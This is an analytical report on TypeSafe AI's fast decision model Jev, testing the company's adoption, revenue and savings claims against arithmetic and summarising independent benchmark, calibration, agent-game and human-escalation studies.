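Even a sharp fall in Jev's use might be normal for an AI model. Using Vercel's data, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If Jev followed that pattern, its use on the gateway would have halved by about 27 October even if its users had no particular complaint. Only a faster fall would suggest that developers were more disappointed with Jev than with other models.

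## The claim that a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev

On 9 October 2026, less than four weeks after Jev's release, TypeSafe AI wrote on its blog that "A third of the Fortune 500 are getting their Jev on". The Fortune 500 is *Fortune* magazine's annual list of the largest American companies by revenue, so a third would be about 167 companies. TypeSafe didn't name the companies in the post. It also refused to name them to the press, according to *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, a Chinese report by 潘 based partly on Bloomberg's coverage.

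The post announced TypeSafe's $870 million funding round, which valued the company at $7.5 billion. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and its partner Martin Casado joined TypeSafe's board. Andreessen Horowitz's post of the same day reportedly gave a lower figure of 25%, or 125 companies, which it described as having integrated Jev. Both firms had an interest in making adoption look strong.

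The two figures could both be right, but without definitions it's impossible to tell. "Integrated" suggests that a company has connected Jev to its own software. "Getting their Jev on" is a joke with no fixed meaning, and it could also cover another 42 or so companies where people had only tried the model. The figures might also come from different dates.

News reports dropped the joke and used firmer language. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, stated as fact that about a third of the Fortune 500 had adopted Jev. 潘 also wrote "adopted" (采用), but attributed the claim to TypeSafe, as did 杨 (2026), in *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*. TypeSafe may have used a stronger word with Bloomberg than on its own blog, or the reporters may have chosen it.

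### From a trial account to a paid system

A company could count as a user of Jev in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Kind of use | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's trial | One person signs up and sends some requests | An account with a company email address |
| Team's pilot | A team tests Jev on the company's data | Several weeks of requests and a named project |
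| Gateway | The company's software reaches Jev through another service | The gateway's customer records |
| Supplier's product | The company buys software that uses Jev | The supplier's announcement and customer list |
| Paid production system | The company's daily work depends on Jev | Invoices, steady traffic and the company's own statement |

An IBM employee's blog post shows how little the first kind can mean. *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya* (Dubois, 2026) describes adding Jev and the open model Laya to a demonstration program that sends customer requests to one of four specialist agents. Dubois published the post on his personal site and noted that the opinions were his own, so it isn't evidence that IBM adopted Jev. But if he had registered with an IBM email address and TypeSafe counted companies by email address, IBM would count as a user.

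Very few such accounts would be enough to reach a third. If employees signed up at random across the 500 companies, 203 accounts would leave about 167 companies with at least one:

500 × (1 − (499 ÷ 500)²⁰³) ≈ 167

Sign-ups would cluster at technology companies, so it would take more than 203 users to reach a third of the Fortune 500. But Jev had reportedly passed a million users within days, and 203 is about one in 5,000 of those. If TypeSafe had counted every company with at least one account, the share should probably have been well above a third. TypeSafe may have applied a stricter test, or it may have been unable to identify most users' employers because they signed up with personal email addresses.

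Companies that use Jev through a gateway are even harder to count. Developers using Netlify's gateway don't need their own keys, according to Netlify's *TypeSafe Jev now available in AI Gateway*, so TypeSafe might see only that a request came from Netlify and could miss the company behind it.

TypeSafe was probably too small to have signed contracts with most of the 167 companies. It had just over 20 employees, according to 潘, and would have had to sign about seven contracts a day to reach 167 in the 24 days since the release. Large companies also tend to review a new supplier's security and legal terms before sending it customer data. In the same post, TypeSafe promised businesses "all the enterprise features you've been asking us for", so some evidently still lacked features they wanted.

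A typical company among the 167 was probably still testing Jev in early October. Some could already have been using it seriously, because a team can start paying for an online service without talking to a salesperson, and some companies may have had private access before the launch.

TypeSafe could settle much of this without naming the companies, by publishing how many of them paid it more than $100 in a month. At Jev's price, $100 buys about 2.4 million requests of 1,000 tokens each, far more than anyone would send while trying it out by hand.

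### Workday

The clearest named example is Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. *Inside Workday CEO Aneel Bhusri's second act* (Nusca, 2026) describes it as a Fortune 500 company. On 13 October, four days after the claim, Workday announced that its AI assistant, Sana, would become the home screen of its software. *Workday makes Sana its new home for AI-driven HR and finance* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the new screen uses Jev to create forms, calendars and approval cards in real time.

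Jev can't write text or code, so "create" needs explaining. According to a SaasRise news summary in *TypeSafe AI*, a company profile on the jobs website Simplify, Workday gives Jev up to 255 ready-made components, the most that a Choice allows, and Jev picks one in under half a second. The summary quotes Joel Hellermark, Workday's chief AI officer, calling interfaces generated in the usual way "quite slow".

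Suppose an employee types "I'd like next Friday off". The options might include a leave request, a team calendar and a payslip. Jev would give the leave request a high probability, and ordinary code would display the form. Another part of the system would have to work out the date and fill it in.

This is a sensible use of a fast model that sometimes makes mistakes. If Jev wrongly picks the payslip, the employee sees the wrong thing and can ask again. A wrong refund is harder to notice and costs money. Workday's choice is therefore good evidence that Jev is fast and accurate enough to arrange a screen, but weaker evidence that a large company would let it approve payments.

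Workday supports more than 80 million users, and Sana is now the default home screen, according to Samuels (2026) in *Workday is moving like a start-up to compete in the AI era*. Far fewer people may see a component chosen by Jev, because some companies may delay the switch to Sana and many visits may not need a new component.

At least one Fortune 500 company, Workday, has built Jev into a product for its customers. But Workday is a software company with its own AI team, so its decision is a poor guide to what a supermarket chain or an insurer would do. Staff at other large companies may also use Jev when they open Workday's new home screen, even if nobody at those companies chose it or has heard of it. TypeSafe could add many such companies to its total without winning another customer.

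Simplify also lists early integrations with LangChain, Langfuse, Arize, Netlify and the data company Snowflake. An integration lets a firm's customers access Jev through the firm's product, but the firm may not rely on Jev in its own work.

### Trillions of tokens a day

TypeSafe also said that Jev was processing trillions of tokens a day, 潘 reports, but it wouldn't disclose its revenue. At the list price of $0.042 per million input tokens, one trillion tokens would bring in:

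1,000,000 × $0.042 = $42,000 a day, or about $15 million a year

"Trillions" implies at least two. The table shows what different volumes would be worth at the list price, and how TypeSafe's valuation compares.

| Tokens per day | Sales per day | Sales per year | Valuation ÷ yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $42,000 | $15.3 million | 489 |
| 2 trillion | $84,000 | $30.7 million | 245 |
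| 5 trillion | $210,000 | $76.7 million | 98 |

At any of these volumes, the valuation was around 100 to 500 times annual sales, so the investors were paying mostly for expected growth.

TypeSafe's real revenue could be quite different. It would be lower if the company gave large customers discounts, handed out free credits or counted its own tests in the total, and higher if some customers also paid fixed fees for support. The yearly figures also depend on the volume staying the same, which is a strong assumption for a model that had been out for less than a month.

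The volume is more informative about how people were using Jev. One trillion tokens a day is a billion requests of 1,000 tokens each, or about 11,600 every second. It would take ten million people trying Jev out, each sending 100 such requests a day, to reach that volume. So if TypeSafe's figure is right, some customers were running Jev automatically on a large scale.

Those customers weren't necessarily in the Fortune 500. A few start-ups with busy products, or one-off jobs such as labelling a large archive, could produce most of the traffic. Even if all of a trillion daily tokens came from the 167 companies, they would spend an average of about $250 a day each, or $92,000 a year. That's a small bill for a company of that size, and a single department could probably approve it.

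If Jev handled one 1,000-token request a day for each of Workday's 80 million users, it would process 80 billion tokens a day, which would cost $3,360 at the list price and is only 8% of one trillion. Workday announced its new home screen after TypeSafe gave the figure, so the screen probably accounts for little or none of the volume in early October.

### Profit and savings

According to 杨, Almeida said that Jev was already profitable after operating costs. This claim seems to be about the product and could leave out much of what the company spends. "Operating costs" might mean only the computers that answer requests, or salaries too. It probably doesn't include the two years of research before the launch.

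Even the broader version is possible on TypeSafe's own figures. If its 20 or so employees cost $400,000 each per year, staff would cost $8 million in total. At one trillion tokens a day, all paid for at the list price, TypeSafe would have about $7.3 million a year left for everything else. It would make a profit if its computing and other expenses came to less than about two cents per million tokens. At higher volumes it could afford to spend more per token, because staff costs would be spread over more tokens.

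TypeSafe probably pays some of its computing bill to Modal Labs, which runs AI models for others. 潘 reports that TypeSafe relied on Modal to handle the surge in demand after the launch. If Almeida's statement is accurate, it partly counters the suspicion that TypeSafe was selling Jev at a loss to attract customers. But it covers a few weeks at most, and no published accounts support it. TypeSafe also planned to spend the new money on hiring, wider deployment and more computing power, so its costs were about to rise.

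TypeSafe also claims to have "saved customers millions of dollars in production already". The launch post's price comparison allows a rough check. Moving a million requests of 1,000 tokens, with short replies, to Jev would save between $168 and about $10,460, depending on the LLM. To save $2 million, customers would have to move about 12 billion such requests from the cheapest LLM or about 190 million from the most expensive.

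At a billion requests a day, Jev would handle 12 billion requests in 12 days and 190 million in less than five hours. The savings claim is plausible if the volume claim is true, and one or two large customers could account for all the savings. But requests save money only when they replace something the customer was already paying for. The developer who checked shop listings with Jev, for example, saved nothing in fees. TypeSafe hasn't published how it calculated the savings, and it may also have counted staff time.

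Savings on fees can also be small compared with the cost of wrong decisions. Simplify carries a summary of a Yahoo Finance article about a company that offers a $250 discount to customers who seem likely to cancel. Each discount given to someone who would have stayed anyway wastes $250. Asking Jev about one customer, with 1,000 tokens of information, costs about one cent less than asking the most expensive LLM in TypeSafe's comparison. If Jev wasted one more discount than the LLM for every 24,000 customers, that would cancel the saving. TypeSafe hasn't said whether its "millions of dollars" figure accounts for such mistakes.

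## The University of Bonn's test on 37 datasets

How often Jev is wrong depends heavily on the task. The widest comparison comes from the University of Bonn, where Deußer and colleagues ran jev-1.13.0 on 37 public datasets of questions with known answers. The datasets cover sentiment, routing, reading comprehension, exam questions, content moderation, contract law and the grading of texts, in more than 200 language varieties. The 346,009 requests took five and a quarter hours and cost $9.15.

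Every test was zero-shot. For each dataset, the researchers wrote one question template, tried it on 20 examples from outside the evaluation data and then froze it. Freezing the templates kept them from adjusting the wording until Jev did well, but it also made each score depend on one wording as well as on the model. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short passage, Jev scored 95.5% in the Bonn test but only 89.3% in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that the different templates caused the gap. On three other datasets that both teams used, Jev's scores were within 1.4 points of each other.

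The Bonn researchers also sent the same requests to two open LLMs, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Instead of letting the models write answers, they read the probability each model assigned to each label. Tang and Zheng found that most early studies lacked this baseline. The comparison still slightly favors Jev, because the researchers had written the templates for Jev and didn't let the LLMs reason before answering.

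### Strong and weak results

| Task (dataset) | Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| School science questions (ARC) | Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Routing requests, 151 options (CLINC150) | Accuracy | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| Routing bank queries, 77 options (Banking77) | Accuracy | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
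| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Accuracy | 91.8% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| Reading questions, 122 language varieties (Belebele) | Accuracy | 86.7% | 77.8% | 68.4% |
| Emotion in short messages (Emotion) | Accuracy | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |
| Unfair terms of service (UNFAIR-ToS) | Micro-F1 | 0.499 | 0.582 | 0.302 |
| Void German contract clauses (AGB-DE) | F1 | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.066 |

Jev does best when the answer depends on the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language. It also scored 99.3% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. In the routing test with 151 options, one option was for requests that fit none of the other 150. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged there, and was right 94.1% of the time when it chose it. A company using Jev to route requests this way would wrongly send about 22 of every 100 requests that fit no department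 to one of its departments.

The low score on emotions is probably due more to the data than to Jev. The labels come from hashtags, which are a poor guide to what a message expresses, and three very different models all scored between 56.9% and 58.5%.

Jev did poorly at deciding whether clauses in consumer contracts were void under German law. About 37 of the 755 clauses were void. Jev's F1 was 0.204, which is higher than the 0.09 a program would get by flagging every clause, but far too low for legal work. Its AUROC was 0.784, which means that when given a void clause and a valid one, it rated the valid one as more likely to be void over a fifth of the time.

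Jev's accuracy also falls steeply in languages with little written material. On Belebele, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, it scored 97.2% in English and at least 90% in 71 of the 122 language varieties, but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. On a test with seven topics, where guessing would score about 14%, it scored over 91% in its best languages and 19.6% in Santali written in the Ol Chiki script. Jev tended to do badly in the same languages on both tests, so a company could use either to get a first idea of how well Jev handles its customers' languages.

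Jev's results on grading were also mixed. Its ratings of how similar two sentences were had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation was only 0.40 for its ratings of how helpful AI-written replies were. Judging helpfulness often requires checking whether a reply is true, which takes more than a quick reading.

### Jev against the open models

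Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. This count overstates Jev's lead, because the models were within two points of each other on 22 datasets. Their margins of error didn't overlap on 11 datasets, and Jev scored higher on all of those.

Jev's large leads over Qwen were mostly in knowledge, common sense and less common languages. Jev led by 15.1 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, by 10.1 on MMLU and by 8.9 on Belebele. Qwen did slightly better at grading, with a higher correlation on nine of 12 rating scales. A company that only sorts English messages would gain little accuracy from choosing Jev over Qwen, though it would avoid running a model. Gemma scored below Jev on all 37 datasets.

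Li, Chang and colleagues compared Jev with 19 LLMs, some of them much larger. Jev scored highest on the harder part of ARC and on a version of MMLU with corrected answers. Outside mathematics, it beat the six small LLMs in every comparison and seven older, larger ones in 68 of 76. The researchers took many of the LLM scores from published reports that had used different prompts, so small differences mean little. But the overall result agrees with Bonn's finding that Jev contains far more knowledge than a small classifier could.

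### Calibration

Jev's Choice probabilities were usually close to its accuracy. Across 279,925 answers from 22 datasets, Deußer and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.028, an average gap of about three percentage points. Jev was too confident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its calibration was worst where its accuracy was lowest. On the emotion labels, the error reached 0.279. Some of that gap may come from wrong labels, which cause confident right answers to be counted as mistakes.

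Qwen's error on the same Choice questions was 0.063, more than twice Jev's. But three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers, and two were the multilingual tests where Jev had an advantage. When the researchers gave each dataset equal weight and included yes/no questions, Jev's average error was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. On this measure, a plain readout from an open LLM was as well calibrated as a model TypeSafe had trained for calibration. RLCD may still help in less common languages, but Jev's data or size could equally explain its lead there.

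Both models' probabilities also separated easy questions from hard ones well. On the bank queries, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the half it was most confident about. Qwen was right on 94.5% of its own most confident half.

Noul answers need more care. On eight datasets with one such question per request, the true answer was yes 51.8% of the time, but Jev's average probability of yes was 46.5%. This small gap can cause many misses at a threshold of 0.5. One dataset tests whether a model can spot prompt injections, which are texts that try to make an AI system disobey its instructions. Jev raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the 60 attacks. Its AUROC was 0.982, so it ranked nearly all the attacks above the harmless texts, and a lower threshold would have caught many more.

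Jev overestimated the probability of "yes" when a request included many yes/no questions. On datasets where each text is checked for up to 28 emotions or eight kinds of unfair term, the correct answer was yes 4.1% of the time, but Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%. Jev answers each question separately, so a high probability for "joy" doesn't lower the probability for "grief".

### Tuning a threshold for unfair terms

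The dataset of unfair terms shows how much a better threshold can help. Jev judged 1,607 passages from terms of service, with a separate Noul for each of eight kinds of unfair term. The researchers used micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all eight questions before calculating F1. Written in counts, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

With a threshold of 0.5 for every question, Jev's micro-F1 was 0.499, or about two mistakes for every unfair term it found. The researchers then used 1,000 labelled examples from outside the evaluation data to choose a threshold for each question, trying values in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one with the highest F1. These thresholds raised the micro-F1 on the evaluation data to 0.748, or about two mistakes for every three unfair terms found.

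An invented example with 100 unfair terms shows how this can happen:

| Threshold | Terms found | Terms missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 95 | 5 | 185 | 0.50 |
| Tuned for each question | 80 | 20 | 33 | 0.75 |

The higher thresholds remove 152 false alarms but miss 15 more terms. Despite its worse F1, the lower threshold is better for a company if a missed term does more harm than about ten false alarms. F1 is a reasonable default for a benchmark, where nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does.

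Tuning helped the open models too, and Qwen finished slightly ahead of Jev at 0.757. For the void German clauses, tuning didn't help Jev, because 0.5 was already the best threshold on the sample. Jev ranked those clauses poorly, and moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

Tuning also takes away some of the convenience of a zero-shot model, because someone has to check 1,000 examples for eight kinds of term.

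### The puzzle of the mathematics questions

TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weak spots, so Deußer and colleagues expected poor results in exam subjects that require calculation. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, Jev scored lower in those subjects, with 59.6% in high-school mathematics. But on MMLU, it got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others. Although it cannot write out intermediate steps, it scored 96.0% in college mathematics and 99.0% in college physics.

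Qwen scored 74.7% on the same calculation-heavy questions and 83.0% on the rest, and Gemma also did worse on the calculations, so easy questions don't explain Jev's result. Jev may instead have seen the questions during training. MMLU has been public for years, and its questions and answers are on many websites.

The researchers tested for two simple kinds of memorisation. They moved every option to a different letter, which would have lowered the accuracy of a model that had memorised "question 12, answer C". Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. They then showed Jev only the subject and the options, to check whether it recognised the right answer without the question. Its accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

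Neither check can detect a model that has memorized the question together with the text of its answer. Such a model would find the answer under any letter and fail without the question, as Jev did, but so would a model that could do the calculations. Changing the numbers in the questions would separate the two explanations, because the memorized answers would be wrong, but the researchers left that test for later work. They consider exposure during training the most plausible explanation.

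Later evidence supports them. Li, Chang and colleagues got almost the same MMLU score for Jev, 91.3%. But on MathQA, a set of word problems that need several steps, Jev scored 75.0%, below all 19 LLMs. Even Mistral-7B, a small model that trailed Jev by at least 13 points on every other benchmark, scored 76.7%. The LLMs may have had the advantage of writing out their work, but a model that could do college mathematics in one step should have little trouble with these problems.

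Jev's stability on MMLU is also unusual. Its accuracy was 94.3% both before and after the letters changed, so it lost at most 6% of its originally correct answers. In the Tencent test, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, it lost 15.7% to 20.1% of them on easy questions with ten options, and at least half on hard ones. Some extra loss is expected because that test used more options and presented each question eight times. But the difference is another reason not to treat Jev's MMLU score as a measure of its ability to calculate.

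### Tasks that need many decisions

Most of the Bonn tests used independent questions, but an AI agent has to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Deußer and colleagues used five games to test Jev on such decisions. At every step, Jev received a description of the situation and a Choice of the permitted actions, and the program carried out the action with the highest probability.

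| Game | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 35.1% | 54.5% | 6.7% | 90.3% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 42.2% | 51.1% | 12.2% | 100% |
| Finding and moving objects (BabyAI-Text) | 20.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Blackjack | 42.6% | 41.2% | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Crossing slippery ice (FrozenLake) | 13.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 74.8% |

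*Share of games won or completed. The reference players are scripted experts or mathematically optimal strategies.*

Jev completed 47 of 134 ALFWorld tasks in rooms from the test's "unseen" set. A typical task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine within 50 steps. Jev's main fault was repeating itself. Nearly 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two actions with the same result, compared with 1.8% for the scripted expert. It once repeated an action 46 times in a row, although each request listed every earlier attempt and its outcome.

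When looking for a mug, for example, Jev can't make a note that the first cupboard was empty. At each step it has to work out from the full history what it has tried and what remains, then choose an action, all in one pass. Qwen had the same restriction but repeated itself less, so the single pass doesn't fully explain Jev's failures in ALFWorld.

In BabyAI-Text, the researchers' software made Jev's loops worse. Each request included only the last three observations, so after Jev had walked into a wall a few times, the next request was identical to the one before. The software reused the stored answer for identical requests, which gave Jev no chance to choose differently. Jev agreed with the scripted expert 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on. Its success rate rose from 20.8% to 25.6% with added advice not to repeat useless actions,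 a difference that could be due to chance.

In FrozenLake, the player has to cross a grid without falling into holes, but may slip sideways on any move, so the safest move is often away from the goal. Jev moved right or down, towards the goal, in all but two of 4,354 decisions. On a fixed set of 500 positions, it chose a best move 32.0% of the time. Explaining the safe strategy in the request raised this to 37.0%. Listing the squares where each move could end, with their probabilities, raised it to 62.4%. Jev could use the consequences of a move when code had calculated them, but couldn't reliably work them out from the rules.

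Blackjack needs no such help, because the right move depends only on the visible cards and well-known strategy. Jev chose the best action in 90.0% of its decisions, more often than Qwen or Gemma. Its share of hands won is a poor measure of how well it chose, because luck matters so much that a player who never risks going over 21 also wins 42.6% of hands.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the memory problem with artificial logs in which users join and leave projects. Jev could always find what had happened to a user on a given day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. But when it had to name a user's current projects after 16 changes, its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Most of its wrong answers gave the user's projects at an earlier point in the log. Jev got every question right when the researchers removed all the other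 users' entries, so it can combine 16 changes but makes mistakes when similar records surround them.

One remedy is for the program to keep a summary of the current state. Jev answered every question correctly when that summary was correct. When the summary left out the latest change, Jev chose the outdated state in 61% to 100% of the cases where that was an option, even though the log included the change. Its confidence barely helped to detect these mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the errors it made without a summary.

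When allowed to reason in writing, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 96% of the questions with two or more changes and rejected 95% of the outdated summaries, in logs of up to 8,000 tokens. For the shop, ordinary code should therefore record whether an order is open, cancelled or refunded, and Jev should judge only the latest message. If a customer disputes the record, a person or a model that can reason should handle the case.

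### Probabilities that don't add up

A program that combines several of Jev's answers also needs them to be consistent. If a message has a 70% chance of being a complaint, it must have a 30% chance of not being one. *Beyond Calibration* tested such rules on 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels. The researchers asked Jev whether each label applied and, in a separate request, whether it didn't.

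The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by an average of 0.064, about five times what its run-to-run variation would produce. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 with a label-probability readout and by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev gave contradictory answers on 32 of 480 pairs, compared with 200 for Qwen's label-probability readout. Jev's answers were therefore more consistent, although the Bonn test found the two models equally well calibrated on average. In nearly all of its contradictions Jev answered yes both times, and most came from texts where it was unsure.

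Jev did worse with all three labels, whose separate yes/no probabilities added up to an average of 1.14 instead of 1. If the shop asked separately whether a message wanted a refund, an exchange or something else, it might get 0.60, 0.34 and 0.20. A single Choice avoids this. But a threshold tuned on a Noul may be wrong for a Choice, and vice versa, because their probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 0.09.

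### Thresholds that fail on new data

Many companies want a guarantee about a whole batch of decisions, for example that at least 95% of the answers they accept without checking will be right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* measured how well such guarantees hold, mainly using short requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible meanings.

Jev gave a probability of 1.00 on 728 Portuguese requests and got 724 of them right. Because Jev rounds its probabilities, this is consistent with good calibration, but if each mistake cost $1,000, it would still be worth paying $1 to check each answer.

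The researchers then set a threshold on English requests and applied it to the same requests in 51 other language versions. The 95% guarantee held in only eight of them. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, 1.2 points above the guaranteed level. The guarantee failed in every version where Jev's accuracy fell by at least that much. Jev's calibration error stayed at or below 0.03 in every language, so good calibration wasn't enough to preserve the guarantee. The threshold had accepted more than 99% of the English answers, including the doubtful ones, and the other languages had more doubtful answers.

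Misspellings and related noise did similar damage, lowering Jev's accuracy by an average of only 0.7 to 2.2 points but breaking the guarantee in nine of 12 tests. More generally, *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant added text can change Jev's decisions.

Jev's calibration can worsen on a new subject. Its calibration error was 0.020 on the Portuguese requests, but 0.076 on news headlines, 0.162 on political claims and 0.171 on tweets about finance. The Bonn average of 0.028 for Choice questions is therefore a poor predictor of the error a company will see on its own data.

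How a company picks the threshold also matters. The natural method is to take a sample with known answers and use the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers are right. Accuracy may be higher in the sample by chance, and the true accuracy at that threshold is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. In 147 of 190 evaluations of Jev and the open model Laya, this method broke the guarantee more than 5% of the time, the limit the researchers had set.

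A stricter method accepts a threshold only if the sample would be unlikely to look so good by chance. It met the researchers' standard in all 190 evaluations, at the price of sending more cases to people. It also needs enough data. If the true accuracy were 95%, the chance of seeing 59 right answers in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Even if every accepted answer in the sample is correct, a company needs at least 59 of them to rule out an accuracy below 95% at the usual 5% significance level. To rule out an accuracy below 99%, it needs 299. The method also assumes that future messages will resemble the sample, so a shop that starts selling in Wales would need a new sample in Welsh.

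## Passing uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model

Escalation works if most of Jev's mistakes are among its less confident answers and a person or a stronger model can correct them. Researchers have tested the idea on police crash reports, social-science texts and comparisons of AI-written answers.

### The cost and accuracy of a two-stage system

Jev judges every case and the second judge sees only some of them, so the average cost per case is:

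cost = Jev's fee + share escalated × second judge's fee

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses this formula to estimate savings. At list prices, 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each cost $0.042 with Jev and $10.50 with the most expensive LLM in TypeSafe's comparison, assuming the LLM's replies are short. If the program escalates 30% of the requests to that LLM, the total is $0.042 + 0.30 × $10.50 = $3.19, 70% less than sending them all to the LLM.

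The saving shrinks as the LLM gets cheaper, because the company pays Jev's fee even for the cases that Jev doesn't settle. Escalation costs less than using the LLM for everything only if:

share escalated < 1 − Jev's fee ÷ LLM's fee

| LLM's fee per 1,000 requests | Cost with 30% escalated | Escalation saves money below |
|---|---|---|
| $10.50 | $3.19 | 99.6% escalated |
| $0.21 | $0.105 | 80% escalated |
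| $0.05 | $0.057 | 16% escalated |

When a person checks the uncertain cases, Jev's fee adds little to the total cost. If an employee checks 300 of 1,000 messages at $1 each, the total is $300.04, of which Jev's fee is $0.04.

Accuracy follows an equally simple rule. On the escalated cases, the two-stage system gives the same answers as the stronger model alone, so the two can differ only on the cases that Jev keeps:

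difference in accuracy = share kept × (Jev's accuracy on kept cases − stronger model's accuracy on kept cases)

Suppose Jev answers 70 of 100 cases and passes the other 30 to a stronger model. If Jev gets 67 of its 70 right and the stronger model would have got 66 of them right, the two-stage system gets one more case right than the stronger model would alone. This holds even if Jev would have done far worse on the other 30, because the stronger model answers those.

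### Police crash reports

Rafe and Das studied escalation to people. Their main run of Jev on Texas crash reports cost $30.22, and at that rate, running it on all five million usable reports from 2017 to 2025 would cost $774. People in the study took a median of 7.4 seconds to answer one question about one report. At that pace, answering one question about all five million would take more than 10,000 hours.

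Three coders with graduate training in transportation safety provided the correct answers for 400 reports. They were given the same question wording as Jev, didn't see its answers, and had to answer from what the report stated, not guess what had happened. Rafe and Das dropped the questions that the coders disagreed on or found unclear.

Jev's F1 against the remaining judgments was 0.908. Two leading LLMs answered the same questions. One scored 0.059 higher, and the other was statistically indistinguishable from Jev. The LLMs had no limit on how long they could reason before answering, so Jev's result is good for a model that answers in a fifth of a second. But all three scores come from cases that people found clear, and they would probably be lower on ambiguous reports.

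Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common the events were. Rafe and Das corrected them by fitting a curve to the human judgments on half of the reports and testing it on the other half. One of their methods converts each probability p into log-odds, adjusts them and converts them back:

log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds(p)

The labels determine a and b. If a were −0.85 and b were 1, for example, the correction would turn 70% into 50% and 90% into 79%. Recalibration cuts Jev's calibration error by more than two-thirds. It also lets an agency estimate how many of the flagged reports are wrong, and therefore how many a person should read.

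Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that number. In the official crash records, each of the nine factors that Rafe and Das could compare with Jev's answers occurred in less than 4% of crashes, so a program that never flagged anything would be over 96% accurate on each of them.

Rafe and Das therefore defined a review budget that counts only flagged reports. The program ranks these reports by probability and accepts as many as it can from the top of the list while keeping a chosen precision, such as 90%. A person reads the rest. The budget is the share of flagged reports that the person reads, and it was 0.8% with all the questions pooled.

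The 99.2% is the share of Jev's flags that a person wouldn't read, not the share that were right. If Jev flagged 1,000 reports, a person would read eight, and up to 99 of the other 992 could still be wrong. So little reading is needed because Jev's flags, taken together, were already close to the 90% target. A target of 99% would normally require much more.

A pooled budget can also hide large differences between questions. If no threshold reaches the target precision for a factor, its budget is 100%, and a person has to read every flag. An agency therefore needs a separate budget for each question. It also has to check some unflagged reports, because the budget doesn't cover events that Jev missed.

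Adding Jev's corrected answers to the official records raised the number of injury and fatal crashes attributed to the nine factors by 10,747 a year. That increase could change which dangers an agency tackles first.

### Labels for social science

Researchers who study politeness, ideology or persuasion often need labels for more texts than people can read. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 LLMs on 18 labelling tasks. Three of the tasks were a pilot, and the main results are based on the other 15.

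Jev scored below the best LLM on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points over all 15. This comparison puts Jev at a disadvantage because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best LLM for each task after seeing the scores, which a researcher with unlabelled texts couldn't do. But the strongest single LLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still scored much higher than Jev, with a median macro-F1 of 66.9 compared with 58.1. Jev led only in identifying features of Indian English, by 4.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

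Jev was much cheaper. It labelled all 7,977 texts for $0.21, while the LLMs cost between $0.34 and $62.99. Ibrahim and Zaki then kept Jev's label when its confidence reached a threshold and used an LLM's label otherwise:

| Second model | Confidence threshold | Accuracy of both together | Accuracy of second model alone | Cost relative to second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 56% |
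| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 63.8% | 62.6% | 84% |

*Medians over the 15 tasks.*

The combination with Haiku is the most attractive. It costs about a quarter as much as Haiku alone and is slightly more accurate, which is possible because the two models make different mistakes. But the researchers tried six thresholds on the same texts they used for scoring, so a gain of one or two points may partly reflect chance in which threshold did best.

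The combination saves little or nothing when the second model is cheap, as in Gemma's row. Gemma cost $0.055 per 1,000 texts and Jev cost $0.027, so by the formula, the combination saves money only if Jev settles at least about half of the texts. Raising the threshold to 0.8 made the combination 13% more expensive than Gemma alone. At the lower threshold, it would have cost 47% more than Gemma alone if Jev's price had been twice as high.

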